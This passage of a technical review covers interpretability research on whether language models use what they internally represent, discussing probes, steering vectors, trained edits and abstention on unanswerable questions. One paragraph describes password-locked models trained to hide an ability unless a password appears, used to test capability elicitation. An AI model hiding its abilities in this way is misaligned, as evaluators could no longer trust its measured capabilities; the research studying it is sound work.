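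A near-perpendicular angle is weak evidence about routing because, as with the tool-use probes, most pairs of directions in such a large space are nearly perpendicular. These cosines were 2 to 13 times what random directions would give, but still small. It's also unclear why refusing to help with a bomb should share a mechanism with detecting that a cotangent is undefined. Du and Hu made a more relevant comparison using the model's own behaviour on impossible questions. They subtracted the average state when the model answered from the average when its response pointed out the problem. The resulting direction had a cosine of 0.40 with the recognition direction, so recognition and behaviour are only partly related.

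### Steering along the recognition direction

The steering results are better evidence. Du and Hu added the recognition direction on answerable questions to see whether models would start treating them as invalid. They also subtracted it on impossible questions that the models had correctly recognised. The table shows how many more replies flipped on the code questions, in percentage points, than with a random vector of the same size.

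| Model | Added: valid question treated as invalid | Subtracted: invalid question treated as valid |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3 14B | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3 8B | 22 | 24 |

In Mistral, the share of valid code questions that the model treated as invalid rose from 2.1 to 12.5 and then 35.4 per cent as the push grew stronger, while a random vector had almost no effect. Something in the later layers clearly responds to the direction of the push. On maths, Mistral again responded to pushes both ways, but Qwen3 14B responded to neither. The models seem to differ partly because some tolerate less disturbance than others. At one medium strength, 9.5 per cent of Mistral's replies degenerated, compared with 31.5 to 45.5 per cent for the other three.

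Both of these tests show control over the behaviour, but they make the model worse, since one produces false alarms and the other removes justified ones. In a coarser test on 16 models, steering reduced invented answers to impossible questions on maths and code, with the weakest effect on SQuAD 2.0.

SQuAD 2.0 is the case closest to a passage that omits the answer. In the stricter test, adding the direction on SQuAD 2.0 flipped only 4 to 24 percentage points more replies than adding a random vector did. The researchers couldn't test subtraction because the four models had recognised at most four of the unanswerable questions.

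Du and Hu conclude that models recognise impossible questions but fail to route that recognition to abstention. This is plausible for maths and code, because the signal is present before the reply begins and strengthening it changes the reply. But it would be equally accurate to say that the connection exists and the ordinary signal is too weak to trigger abstention. The angle between the signal's direction and the refusal direction doesn't show whether the connection is missing or weak.

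### Feature steering in vision-language models

The effect of steering also varies with the kind of missing information in models that take images as well as text. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, steer with features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few active features out of a large dictionary, each with its own direction:

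hidden state ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + constant

Most of the strengths a₁, a₂ and so on are zero for any given input. The researchers look for features that are more active when the model abstains, and for features that are more active when it answers. They add the directions of the top three abstention features to the prompt's hidden states and subtract those of the top three answering features. A gate scales the combined vector by how active the abstention features already are, so that the hidden states change less for answerable questions.

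To find the features, they wrote multiple-choice questions about images, with "Unanswerable" as one of the options. They made questions unanswerable in four ways: pairing the question with the wrong image, asking about an object that isn't in the image, including a false assumption, or removing the correct option. They kept only the unanswerable questions for which the model had correctly picked "Unanswerable". The features may therefore reflect that the model is about to pick that option more than that the question lacks evidence.

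On LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, this gave a better balance of correct answers and justified abstentions than methods that reject finished answers when the model seems uncertain. It worked best when the image and the question didn't belong together. It worked less well when the right option was missing from the list, and in that case rejecting uncertain answers remained competitive.

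In a text-only test on a small Qwen model, the researchers took the features from unanswerable maths problems. Steering with these features helped most on other maths problems and had limited success on MuSiQue, which matches the pattern in Du and Hu's results. A vector can make a model act on an obvious mismatch or a familiar kind of impossibility, but it helps less when the model has to notice that one needed fact is missing.

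### Missed medical hazards

The experiments so far try to change whether a model answers, but Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to correct the answers themselves. They gave models 400 patient descriptions, 144 of which physicians had judged to involve a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen2.5-7B flagged 65 of the 144 (45.1 per cent), but a linear probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

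The researchers subtract one figure from the other and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its output. But the two figures measure different things, since an AUROC is not a share of hazards detected. Each is also misleading on its own. The 45.1 per cent comes from a keyword search that missed some valid warnings, such as advice to contact the patient's doctor. A better search raises it to 72.9 per cent.

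The probe's score benefits from the way the researchers assembled the cases. Half are invented cases written by a physician, and half are real messages from patients. The invented half contains 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 harmless cases. A classifier that recognised nothing but the source of a text would have an AUROC of

0.5 + (132/144 − 68/256) / 2 ≈ 0.83

The probe also uses an average over all tokens in the prompt, while the model computes its reply from the last token. Even with these caveats, a real gap may well remain, but its size is uncertain.

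Basu and colleagues then tried four ways to correct the missed hazards:

- Concept steering used Steerling-8B, a model with a built-in layer of 33,732 named medical concepts whose values a researcher can overwrite.
- Feature steering set the 20 sparse-autoencoder features most associated with hazards in Qwen to the levels they had in correctly flagged cases.
- "Activation patching" added a vector at layer 22 of Qwen, the average state for flagged hazards minus the average for missed ones. This is steering in the sense used here, because the vector is the same for every case.
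- Truthfulness steering added a vector built in the same way at layer 23.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct warnings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept steering | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Feature steering | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Random features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| "Patching", strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| "Patching", strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
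| Truthfulness steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random vector, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Truthfulness steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Concept steering corrected a fifth of the missed hazards, but steering with random concepts corrected more, so the corrections are not evidence that the choice of concept helped. Feature steering changed nothing. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, but steering random features changed nothing either, so the edit may have been too weak to affect any reply. If so, the result is little evidence about hazard features.

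The last two methods did better than chance at high strength. At strength 5, truthfulness steering corrected ten more cases than it spoiled, while the random vector spoiled six more than it corrected. The best result in the study came from truthfulness steering at strength 10, which still left 76 per cent of the missed hazards uncorrected. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random vector at that strength.

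Even the best result may be too favourable, because the vector came from the same hazards that the researchers then tried to correct, and the main comparison counts only hazardous cases. A vector that made the model warn about everything would correct all 79 missed hazards and lose none of the 65 correct warnings, but it would also raise false alarms on the 256 harmless cases.

### Geometric relations

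Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, tested models on computer-aided design sketches, which consist of lines, circles and other elements. They described each sketch as plain text and asked how two elements relate, with eight options such as parallel, tangent or no constraint. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the eight options, on which guessing scores about 0.125. Across eight models, linear probes scored 0.68 to 0.73, while the models' own choices scored 0.03 to 0.34.

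Some of this gap comes from the models' bias toward certain labels rather than from geometry. Mistral 7B, for example, chose "coincident" 99.8 per cent of the time. Correcting for each model's bias raised the range of scores to between 0.14 and 0.38, still far below the probes. A decision-tree method trained on the raw measurements scored about 0.70 without any language model, so the probes had learned a task that can be done from the input alone. Probes on untrained copies of the models scored around 0.5.

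The researchers then tried two interventions on three of the models. In the patching test, they added a fixed amount of noise to the tokens of one element and kept only the examples where this changed the probe's prediction. They then restored that element's original hidden states at a single layer. At layer 4, this brought back the probe's original prediction in 75 to 84 per cent of those examples. The test shows how the information reaches the probe, but not whether the model's own choice depends on it.

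The steering test used the difference between the average hidden states for "no constraint" and "parallel" to try to move the model's choice from the first to the second. At the greatest steering strength, at most 7 per cent of choices flipped to "parallel", and random vectors did about as well. Training a small correction to the weights worked far better.

The edits may have failed partly because of where they were made. Liang and colleagues changed the hidden states of the two elements, which come earlier in the prompt than the point where the model chooses. They tried two layers. One was the probe's best layer, which was layer 26 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B. Csordás and colleagues found that changes to earlier tokens in the second half of a network hardly affect later tokens. The other was layer 4, which leaves many layers for the edit to spread but may come before the relation has fully formed.

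### An agent that walks into walls

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in a small grid drawn in text, where it must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three failures the researchers examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but tried to move that way anyway.

The belief-action gap is the value an agent loses by not taking the best action given its own estimate of where it is. Suppose a probe indicates that the agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to being in cell A and 0.2 to being in cell B. Moving up is worth 1 in cell A and 0 in cell B, and moving left is worth 0 in cell A and 1 in cell B. Moving up then has an expected value of 0.8 and moving left 0.2, so an agent that moves left has a gap of 0.6.

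Over 3,194 moves, the average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to act at once to 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. The decoded estimate of its position became less precise after reasoning, so the improvement didn't come from a better estimate of position. However, these figures depend on inferred values for the cells, and before reasoning those values predicted the model's moves only 29.2 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for choosing one of the four directions at random.

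To see what controls the model's move, Okcu and colleagues transplanted written reasoning from one decision into another and forced the model to act. The action followed the transplanted text. Editing the hidden states during reasoning gave only limited control, even when the edits targeted information that probes could read very well. One difference is that transplanted text supplies new hidden states at each of its tokens in every layer, while a targeted edit changes a small part of them and leaves the original text in place for later layers to use again.

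### Why abstention is easier to steer

Sadeghi and Becker tested abstention and correction on the same questions. They had three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters answer 4,000 trivia questions from PopQA six times each, once with the most probable answer and five times with random sampling. They sorted wrong first answers using the five samples. If any sample was right, the model could reach the correct answer. If none was, they counted the error as uncertain when at most two samples repeated it and as confident when at least four did.

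The researchers then steered towards "unknown". Abstention rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on uncertain errors but by only 2 to 5 points on confident ones. Steering rarely produced a correct answer where one was possible. This counts less against steering than it might seem to, because the vector pointed towards abstention and did not favour the right answer.

One vector can work for abstention on every prompt because the reply is much the same each time, but a vector that favoured the right answer would have to change from prompt to prompt, as the answer does. Patching can supply this item-specific information. When Karim and colleagues patched single components in the KEY1 task, they recovered 18 to 36 per cent of the lost margin. But they had to copy from a successful run on the same item, and nobody has such a run when the right answer is unknown.

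This can't be the whole explanation, because a hazard warning and the label "parallel" are also the same on every prompt, and steering towards them worked poorly or not at all. The choice of direction probably matters too. Lavi and colleagues, who could make models abstain on nearly everything, selected their direction for its effect on the reply, whereas Liang and colleagues chose their later layer by how well a probe could read it.

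Sadeghi and Becker found that these are different criteria. They compared a range of directions given by

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the two group averages, Σ describes how the hidden states vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives the direction that best separates the groups, and a very large one gives the plain difference of averages. The earlier example of a consistent quirk shows what happens in between. The averages differ by 4 in the first number and 1 in the second, and the variances within each group are 4 and 0.01.

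| λ | Weights on the two numbers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 100 | 1 to 100 |
| 1 | 0.80 and 0.99 | about 1 to 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.038 and 0.010 | about 3.8 to 1 |
| Very large | In proportion to 4 and 1 | 4 to 1 |

The first direction detects well, but the two groups differ mainly in the first number, and a push along this direction changes almost nothing except the second. In tests on truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths in three models, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference between the groups' averages as the best probing direction was in 59 of 60 combinations. Reusing a good probe as a steering vector is therefore a poor test of whether a model can use the information the probe detects. The two kinds of direction were less clearly distinct for "unknown", which may be another reason abstention is easier to steer.

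Steering towards "unknown" also makes models abstain on questions they would have answered correctly. Sadeghi and Becker tried to prevent this by steering only when a probe flagged the question. They decided in advance that this method should keep at least 80 per cent of the abstention that steering added on uncertain errors, and at most half of what it added on correct answers. The probe reduced abstention on correct answers, but the method met the full standard only on Qwen.

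## Small trained edits that raise a frozen model's accuracy

The steering vectors described so far were mostly averages of hidden states. Researchers can also train an edit, adjusting it until the model gives more right answers. Luo and colleagues trained one on αNLI, a task in which the model picks the more plausible of two explanations, and raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 50.8 to 72.5 per cent. The edit has only 0.23 per cent as many parameters as the frozen model, so it seems unlikely to contain much knowledge of everyday events. This suggests that the model already had most of what it needed but failed to use it.

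This argument depends on the difference between eliciting an ability the model already had and teaching it one it lacked. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure that difference. It points out that a model with a latent ability and a model without it can score the same before training, and that both can improve with training. A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether training elicited the ability or taught it.

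### How the edits work

Luo and colleagues' own method is the MLP writer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, it works as follows:

1. The frozen model processes the prompt up to layer 12.
2. A small MLP reads the hidden state r at five tokens: the last one, and those a quarter, half, three quarters and seven eighths of the way through the prompt.
3. For each of these tokens, the MLP computes a direction u of length 1 and a strength a, and changes the hidden state to r' = r + a‖r‖u(r), where ‖r‖ is the length of r.
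4. The model continues from the altered states, and the same thing happens at layers 16 and 20.

If r is (3, 4), its length is 5. With u = (0, 1) and a = 0.3, the edit adds 0.3 × 5 × (0, 1) = (0, 1.5), so r' is (3, 5.5). The direction depends on r, so different prompts receive different edits. Training changes only the MLP, to make the right answer more probable.

LoFiT selects about a tenth of the model's attention heads and adds a learned vector to the output of each. These vectors are the same for every prompt. LoReFT rewrites part of the hidden state at fixed positions. In the version tested here, it replaces the state's components along eight learned directions in every layer.

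LoRA changes the weights slightly by adding the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, a rank-3 correction has 2 × 3 × 1,000 = 6,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. A model with LoRA is not strictly frozen, but it shows what a similar amount of training can do when the weights can change.

### Accuracy on the training task

The table gives accuracy on αNLI, in per cent, for three sizes of Qwen2.5. Each method learned from the same 5,000 items.

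| Method | Trained parameters at 1.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | none | 50.8 | 66.6 | 77.6 |
| MLP writer | 3.6 million | 72.5 | 75.5 | 80.7 |
| LoFiT | 4,400 | 72.6 | 78.3 | 81.4 |
| LoReFT | 690,000 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 82.2 |

The MLP writer made one pass over the items, and the other two methods made three. With three passes, the MLP writer's accuracy on the 1.5B model fell to 70.7 per cent, so the difference in passes doesn't explain its lower scores. LoReFT's 3B result comes from a second attempt with a lower learning rate, because its standard settings left accuracy at chance.

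In a separate comparison with 15,000 items and three passes, the MLP writer raised the 7B model's accuracy from 77.5 to 82.4 per cent. At 1.5B it again reached 72.5 per cent, while LoRA reached 78.5 per cent with about the same number of parameters. Keeping the weights frozen therefore loses some accuracy on this task.

Luo and colleagues disclose an error in their code that affects all the MLP writer's αNLI results. The code padded shorter prompts on the left to process them in batches, but ignored this padding when it located the five tokens to edit. On about 45 per cent of the training items, the edit meant for the last token landed in the padding. The other four edits come earlier, so they must have landed there too, and the writer probably learned nothing from these items.

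The error made little difference to accuracy. Correcting the positions for the finished writer raised its score from 72.8 to 73.1 per cent, and a writer retrained with correct positions scored 71.3 per cent, compared with 70.6. The researchers' finding that editing five tokens beats editing only the last one by 5.6 points is less secure, because during training the edit meant for the last token usually went somewhere else.

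### Few parameters and few examples

LoFiT provides the best evidence for a latent ability. Its vectors are the same for every prompt, so they can't contain the answer to any particular item. The frozen model's own computation must therefore separate the better explanation from the worse one. The MLP writer is weaker evidence, because a network with 3.6 million parameters could compute part of the answer from its input hidden states, as a flexible probe could.

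The small amount of training data needed also suggests that training elicits knowledge the model already had. One pass through 5,000 items raised the 1.5B model's accuracy by 19.7 points, which is 86 per cent of the 22.9-point gain from three passes through 100,000 items. The label on a two-option item holds at most one bit, so 5,000 labels hold at most 5,000 bits, or 625 bytes. That seems too little to teach a model what usually happens in everyday life.

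But a classifier can learn a lot from few labels. The text classifiers that Choo and colleagues trained on 1,600 requests did well without using any hidden states from the models under study. The αNLI experiments also didn't use training sets much smaller than 5,000 items, although a few dozen items should show the difference between eliciting and teaching most clearly.

Even if the ability was latent in the frozen model, the evidence may not have been in its hidden states before the edit. LoFiT's vectors change what the later layers compute, so the better explanation might become distinguishable only in the edited run. Training a probe to pick the right explanation from the unedited model's hidden states would test this. Luo and colleagues say the frozen model's hidden states contain evidence that the model doesn't use in its answer, but on αNLI they infer this from the gain in accuracy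 and report no such probe.

### Choosing by position

The frozen 1.5B model scored 50.8 per cent, about what guessing between two options would give, and it seems to nearly always pick the same position. Luo and colleagues swapped the two explanations in each item, so a model that judges content should switch to the other option number. The frozen model switched on only 5 per cent of items, while the model with the MLP writer switched on 78 per cent.

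On the 95 per cent of items where the frozen model kept the same position, it was right in one order and wrong in the other. Its accuracy averaged over both orders must therefore lie between

0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0 = 47.5 per cent

and

0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 52.5 per cent

The score would be close to 50 per cent no matter how well the hidden states distinguished the explanations. With the writer, the model still kept its position on 22 per cent of items, and being right on half of them contributes 11 points. The model must then be right on about 79 per cent of the remaining items to score 72.5 per cent overall, assuming its accuracy is similar in both orders.

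Part of the 22-point gain may therefore come from stopping the model from favouring option 1 regardless of content. This is an inference from the published figures; the researchers cite the swap only to show that the writer makes the model respond to the options' content. As with the direct question about sufficiency, the model could always favour option 1 but give it a larger lead when it is right. Subtracting a single number from that lead would then correct the choices, and anyone could estimate that number from unlabelled items if each option is right half the time.

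Luo and colleagues do not report this baseline for αNLI. If one number were enough to raise the frozen model's accuracy to 70 per cent, the evidence would already have been in its scores, and the writer would have done little more than remove a bias. If accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, the writer would have done more than that, but its effect could still be either elicitation or teaching.

Results on other tasks fit the explanation that large gains come from correcting an unusually low starting score. The frozen 1.5B model scored 74.1 per cent on HellaSwag, the sentence-completion task, and 68.6 per cent on PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physical tasks. Writers trained on each task added 3.6 and 7.4 points respectively. The frozen 3B model scored only 63.0 per cent on HellaSwag, and there the writer added 21 points. The 3B model may have done worse than the smaller model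 because it had trouble with the form of the question. On αNLI, the frozen 7B model clearly responds to content, so the gain of about 5 points there is probably a better guide to what the edit adds beyond such corrections.

### Questions a model could answer but declined

The results on passage-based datasets are a clearer case of elicitation. Luo and colleagues trained an MLP writer on 600 answerable questions from the curated version of MuSiQue, this time with answers in the model's own words. They prompted the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage lacked the information. On new answerable questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 31.9 to 75.6 per cent.

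The frozen model scores low mostly because it declines to answer. It was right in 63.7 per cent of the answers it gave across answerable and unanswerable questions. Together with its answer-or-abstain accuracy of 62.5 per cent, this implies that it declined about 57 per cent of the answerable questions and was right on about 74 per cent of those it attempted. If it had attempted every answerable question with the same accuracy, it would have scored about 74 per cent, close to the score with the writer.

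The passages contained the needed information, and the model could apparently already extract it for most of the questions it declined. Training on 600 examples was enough to make it answer them. But the writer may only have stopped the model from replying "unanswerable", which is harmful when the passage is insufficient.

### Performance on other tasks

If an edit released a general ability to weigh two options, it should also help on tasks it wasn't trained on. The table shows the scores, in per cent, of the methods trained on αNLI when tested on a two-option version of HellaSwag and on BoolQ.

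| Task and model size | Frozen model | MLP writer | LoFiT | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, 1.5B | 74.1 | 70.5 | 74.8 | 70.0 |
| HellaSwag, 7B | 86.0 | 86.9 | 83.4 | 64.5 |
| BoolQ, 1.5B | 72.2 | 69.4 | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| BoolQ, 7B | 81.7 | 82.3 | 79.1 | 65.4 |

LoReFT, the most accurate of the three on αNLI, lost 21.5 points on HellaSwag at 7B. It seems to have learned something specific to αNLI that hurts accuracy on other tasks. Only the MLP writer improved on the frozen 7B model on both tasks, by less than a point each. At 1.5B, it lowered accuracy on both.

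Some edits raised accuracy on tasks they were not trained on, so they can teach more than the quirks of their training set. The αNLI writer raised the 1.5B model's accuracy on PIQA from 68.7 to 72.9 per cent, and LoRA raised HellaSwag from 73.6 to 79.5 per cent. LoRA's gain on HellaSwag was larger than that of any method that left the weights alone, so changing weights does not always do more damage than editing hidden states.

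### Adding a prefix from the model's own hidden states

*INTACT* (Tire, Tejaswi and colleagues, 2026) trains the largest of the added components, an encoder with 107 million parameters, about 30 times as many as the MLP writer for a 1.5B model. The encoder reads the frozen model's last-layer hidden states and produces four vectors, which go after the question as if they were extra tokens. The model processes the longer input, the encoder reads the new hidden states, and this repeats until there are 16 vectors. The model then writes its solution as usual.

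This lets the encoder return late evidence to the bottom of the network, where every layer can process it again. But when the researchers retrained the encoder to produce all its vectors from the question's hidden states alone, without this repeated feedback, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by only 2 points. The main effect was much longer solutions.

In the first stage of training, the vectors replace the opening steps of a written solution, and the encoder learns to make the frozen model continue as it would if given those steps. The second stage rewards correct answers. After training on 385,000 maths examples, the encoder raised GSM8K accuracy from 75.8 to 79.3 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B and from 77.6 to 79.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B.

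The gain for Llama 3.1 8B looks much larger, from 72.3 to 83.6 per cent, but the frozen model often kept writing after giving its answer. When Tire and colleagues used the chat format the model was trained on, the frozen model stopped properly and scored 78.4 per cent. Changing the format, without any training, therefore produced 6.1 of the 11.3 points, more than half of the apparent gain.

To measure how much a general instruction could achieve, the researchers also trained 16 vectors that stay the same for every question. They did this with Llama 3.2 3B and a broader training set of maths, science and code. The figures are average accuracies in per cent:

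| | Maths | Science | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 68.8 | 57.4 | 42.6 |
| Same vectors for every question | 70.9 | 64.6 | 48.5 |
| INTACT | 71.1 | 73.6 | 61.6 |

In maths, the constant vectors account for nearly all of the gain. They account for only about 44 per cent of it in science and 31 per cent in commonsense, so the vectors made for each question add a great deal in those two areas. Tire and colleagues argue that the maths vectors also carry information specific to each question, because giving the 8B model vectors made for a different question lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 84.4 to 70.9 per cent. But the wrong vectors may lower accuracy by introducing details of another problem, so the drop doesn't show how much the right vectors help.

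The commonsense result favours elicitation, since the encoder probably didn't learn commonsense facts from maths and code data that had no commonsense questions. It may have learned to make the model work through a question before choosing an answer, which would help in any subject. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same data gave a score 6.2 points lower than INTACT's on commonsense, though 2.5 points higher on maths.

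### Steering a base model towards reasoning

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, look for latent ability in base models. They pair each base model with a reasoning model derived from it, and build a hybrid:

1. A sparse autoencoder sorts sentences from the reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
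2. The researchers train one steering vector per kind, which makes the base model take that kind of step.
3. The base model writes the solution while the reasoning model follows along. Where the two would choose the same next token, nothing happens.
4. Where they disagree, the reasoning model's hidden state determines which vector to add to the base model.

The measure is the share of the accuracy gap between base and reasoning model that the hybrid closes. For four reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed about 76 per cent of the gap on average. For four models that had learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions, the reported average is 11 per cent. (The published results for the individual tests average 8 to 9 per cent.)

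The fairest comparison is between two reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B with almost equal scores, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by imitation. On GSM8K, the hybrid closed 94 per cent of the gap for the first and 32 per cent for the second. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while imitation adds new kinds of step. They acknowledge that their method may also be worse at finding vectors for models trained by imitation.

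Controls on two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning show that the choice of vectors matters. The full method closed about 77 per cent of the gap. Choosing the kind of step at random closed 20 to 28 per cent, and using random vectors of the same length instead made the base model worse.

The hybrid still relies on the reasoning model to decide where to steer and which vector to use. Steering 5 to 12 per cent of the tokens could in principle pass on the answer, although the researchers argue that it can't. A choice among 15 vectors can carry up to 3.9 bits, so ten choices can carry up to 39, and a three-digit answer needs only about 10. Choices of steps such as "check the result" are unlikely to encode an answer, but they do convey the reasoning model's judgement of what to do next.

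On GSM8K, the 32B base model started at 69.5 per cent, below the 7B model's 71.5 per cent. Some of the larger model's recovered accuracy may therefore come from presenting and finishing its answers properly.

### An experiment to separate elicitation from learning

Donoway and colleagues propose a measure of how much a model has to learn from its training data. Before each training item, they record the model's surprise at the right label, −log₂ of the probability it gave. They add these up and subtract what the same number of new items would cost the finished model. With n items, the excess description length is

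EDL = Σ (surprise at item i before training on it) − n × (average surprise of the finished model on new items)

If the labels are random, nothing the model memorises helps on new items, and the result is about zero.

Two models might both start with a loss of 1 bit per item, the same as guessing between two options, and end at 0.6 bits. The first model's loss falls steadily over the first 20 items and then stays level. Over those items it averages 0.2 bits above the final loss, for a total excess of 4 bits. The second model's loss takes 2,000 items to fall, so its total excess is 400 bits, which means it had to absorb a hundred times as much from the data to reach the same loss.

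A small total would suggest elicitation, since a few examples can show a model which of its existing abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues warn that learning an answer's format also produces rapid early improvement. Learning a position habit would probably have the same effect. Their argument relies on theory and simplified examples, so the measure needs to be calibrated on models whose abilities are known.

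In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, so the model is known to have the ability. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring it out without the password. Training on one hidden ability could also release others, even some locked with a different password.

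For αNLI, the experiment could combine these ideas:

1. Present every item in both orders, and correct the frozen model's preference for one position before measuring any gain.
2. Prepare two comparison models with the same corrected score, one that hides the ability behind a password and one that never acquired it.
3. Train LoFiT on all three models with 10, 30, 100, 300 and more items, and compare accuracy and EDL at each size.
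4. Repeat the training with labels from an arbitrary rule that no model could know in advance.
5. Test each edited model on related tasks that were not in the training data.

If the ordinary model improved as quickly as the locked one, and much faster than the model without the ability, elicitation would be the better explanation. If LoFiT learned the arbitrary rule just as fast, its 4,400 parameters would no longer be evidence that the model already had the ability.

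A slow improvement would be harder to interpret. In a locked model, at least one input, the password, already connects the ability to the model's answers. An ordinary model may represent which explanation is better without having learned to use that information to choose. An edit would then have to build the connection, which could take many examples even though the evidence was present from the start.

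## Answering and abstaining in the same forward pass

The MLP writer that made Qwen2.5-7B answer more MuSiQue questions also made it answer questions it should have declined. Luo and colleagues trained their writers for these datasets only on answerable questions, where "unanswerable" is always the wrong reply. Half of the test questions have no answer, so the published answer-or-abstain accuracy is the average of the share of answerable questions the model gets right (a) and the share of unanswerable ones it declines (r). This gives

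r = 2 × answer-or-abstain accuracy − a

On the full version of MuSiQue, the frozen model scores 0.508 and a is 0.072, so r is 0.944. With the writer alone, a rises to 0.451 but the score falls to 0.227, so r is 0.003. The table gives the same calculation for all four datasets, as percentages.

| Dataset | Answerable, right: frozen | With writer | Unanswerable, declined: frozen | With writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
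| SQuAD 2.0 | 89.0 | 93.8 | 76 | 12 |
| RepLiQA | 63.2 | 73.5 | 61 | 20 |
| MuSiQue-Curated | 31.9 | 75.6 | 93 | 3 |
| MuSiQue-Full | 7.2 | 45.1 | 94 | under 1 |

The frozen model scored 0.508 on MuSiQue-Full, barely above the 0.5 that a system would get by always abstaining. The published precision of its answers implies that it also declined about four fifths of the answerable questions. The writer changed the model from declining nearly every question to answering nearly every one.

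### Training data and the trade between answers and abstentions

Reinforcement learning on solvable problems has a similar effect. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on competition maths. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30 per cent of the unanswerable problems in UMWP, a set of maths word problems, before training and 8 per cent afterwards. When they replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, it declined to answer 85 per cent, and its accuracy on the school maths problems of GSM8K was 85 per cent instead of 90.

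So training can improve a model's answers without making it lose the ability to abstain. Whether it does depends heavily on whether the training ever rewards abstaining. The remedy may have a larger downside than the GSM8K figure suggests. The same model declined 99 per cent of the unanswerable questions in SelfAware, but all of the answerable test questions were about maths, so the study doesn't show how many ordinary factual questions it would now decline.

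*DeclineCraft* (2026) reports the opposite trade-off in models that answer using retrieved documents. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to abstain raised its rate of correct abstention from 35.7 to 89.3 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 49.1 to 22.7 per cent. The fine-tuned model declined 395 answerable questions, 43.2 per cent of which the original model had answered correctly. These lost answers account for about 24 of the 26 percentage points by which accuracy fell.

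*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes an intervention that made reasoning models abstain more on unanswerable questions, while their accuracy on answerable ones stayed close to the original in most settings.

### How an edit disturbs the sufficiency score

If a writer removes the model's own abstentions, a system could decide when to abstain by scoring the hidden state along the sufficiency direction. The safest way is to run the model twice, with the writer to get the answer and without it to get the score. Luo and colleagues wanted to get both from one run, which means scoring a hidden state that the writer has already changed.

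The earlier worked example used the direction (0.8, 0.6). A sufficient input at (3, 5) scored 5.4 and an insufficient one at (2, 0) scored 1.6. Suppose the writer moves the sufficient input to (0, 4) and the insufficient one to (3, 1). They now score 2.4 and 3.0, so the insufficient input incorrectly ranks higher. If the writer had changed both scores by the same amount, the ranking would have stayed the same and only the threshold would have needed to change.

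The table shows AUROCs for how well the direction ranks inputs from HellaSwag, which was not used to fit the direction or the edits. The last column shows the effect of the repair described below.

| Writer and model size | Unedited | Edited | Edited, then repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP writer, 1.5B | 0.919 | 0.836 | 0.888 |
| MLP writer, 3B | 0.922 | 0.891 | 0.908 |
| MLP writer, 7B | 0.968 | 0.952 | 0.965 |
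| LoFiT, 1.5B | 0.919 | 0.751 | 0.872 |
| LoReFT, 1.5B | 0.919 | 0.738 | 0.892 |
| LoRA, 1.5B | 0.919 | 0.784 | 0.888 |
| LoRA, 3B | 0.922 | 0.921 | 0.893 |

LoFiT adds the same vectors on every prompt, and adding a constant to every score can't change their ranking. The damage it does must therefore come from how later layers respond to the added vectors, which differs from prompt to prompt.

The MLP writer's damage shrinks as the model grows, and on αNLI at 7B the edit improves the ranking from 0.985 to 0.995. But size alone doesn't prevent interference. When the researchers trained the 7B writer on MuSiQue instead of αNLI and fitted a direction to the edited states, the HellaSwag AUROC was 0.917 on unedited runs and 0.858 on edited ones. Interference also appears with human labels on SQuAD 2.0, where the αNLI writer lowered the AUROC from 0.836 to 0.782 at 1.5B and from 0.872 to 0.835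 at 3B.

One could avoid the problem by scoring the hidden state before the first edit, which the MLP writer makes at layer 12 in the 1.5B model. But at that depth, the direction may capture little more than the surface cue found at layer 11 on αNLI.

### Undoing the edit before scoring

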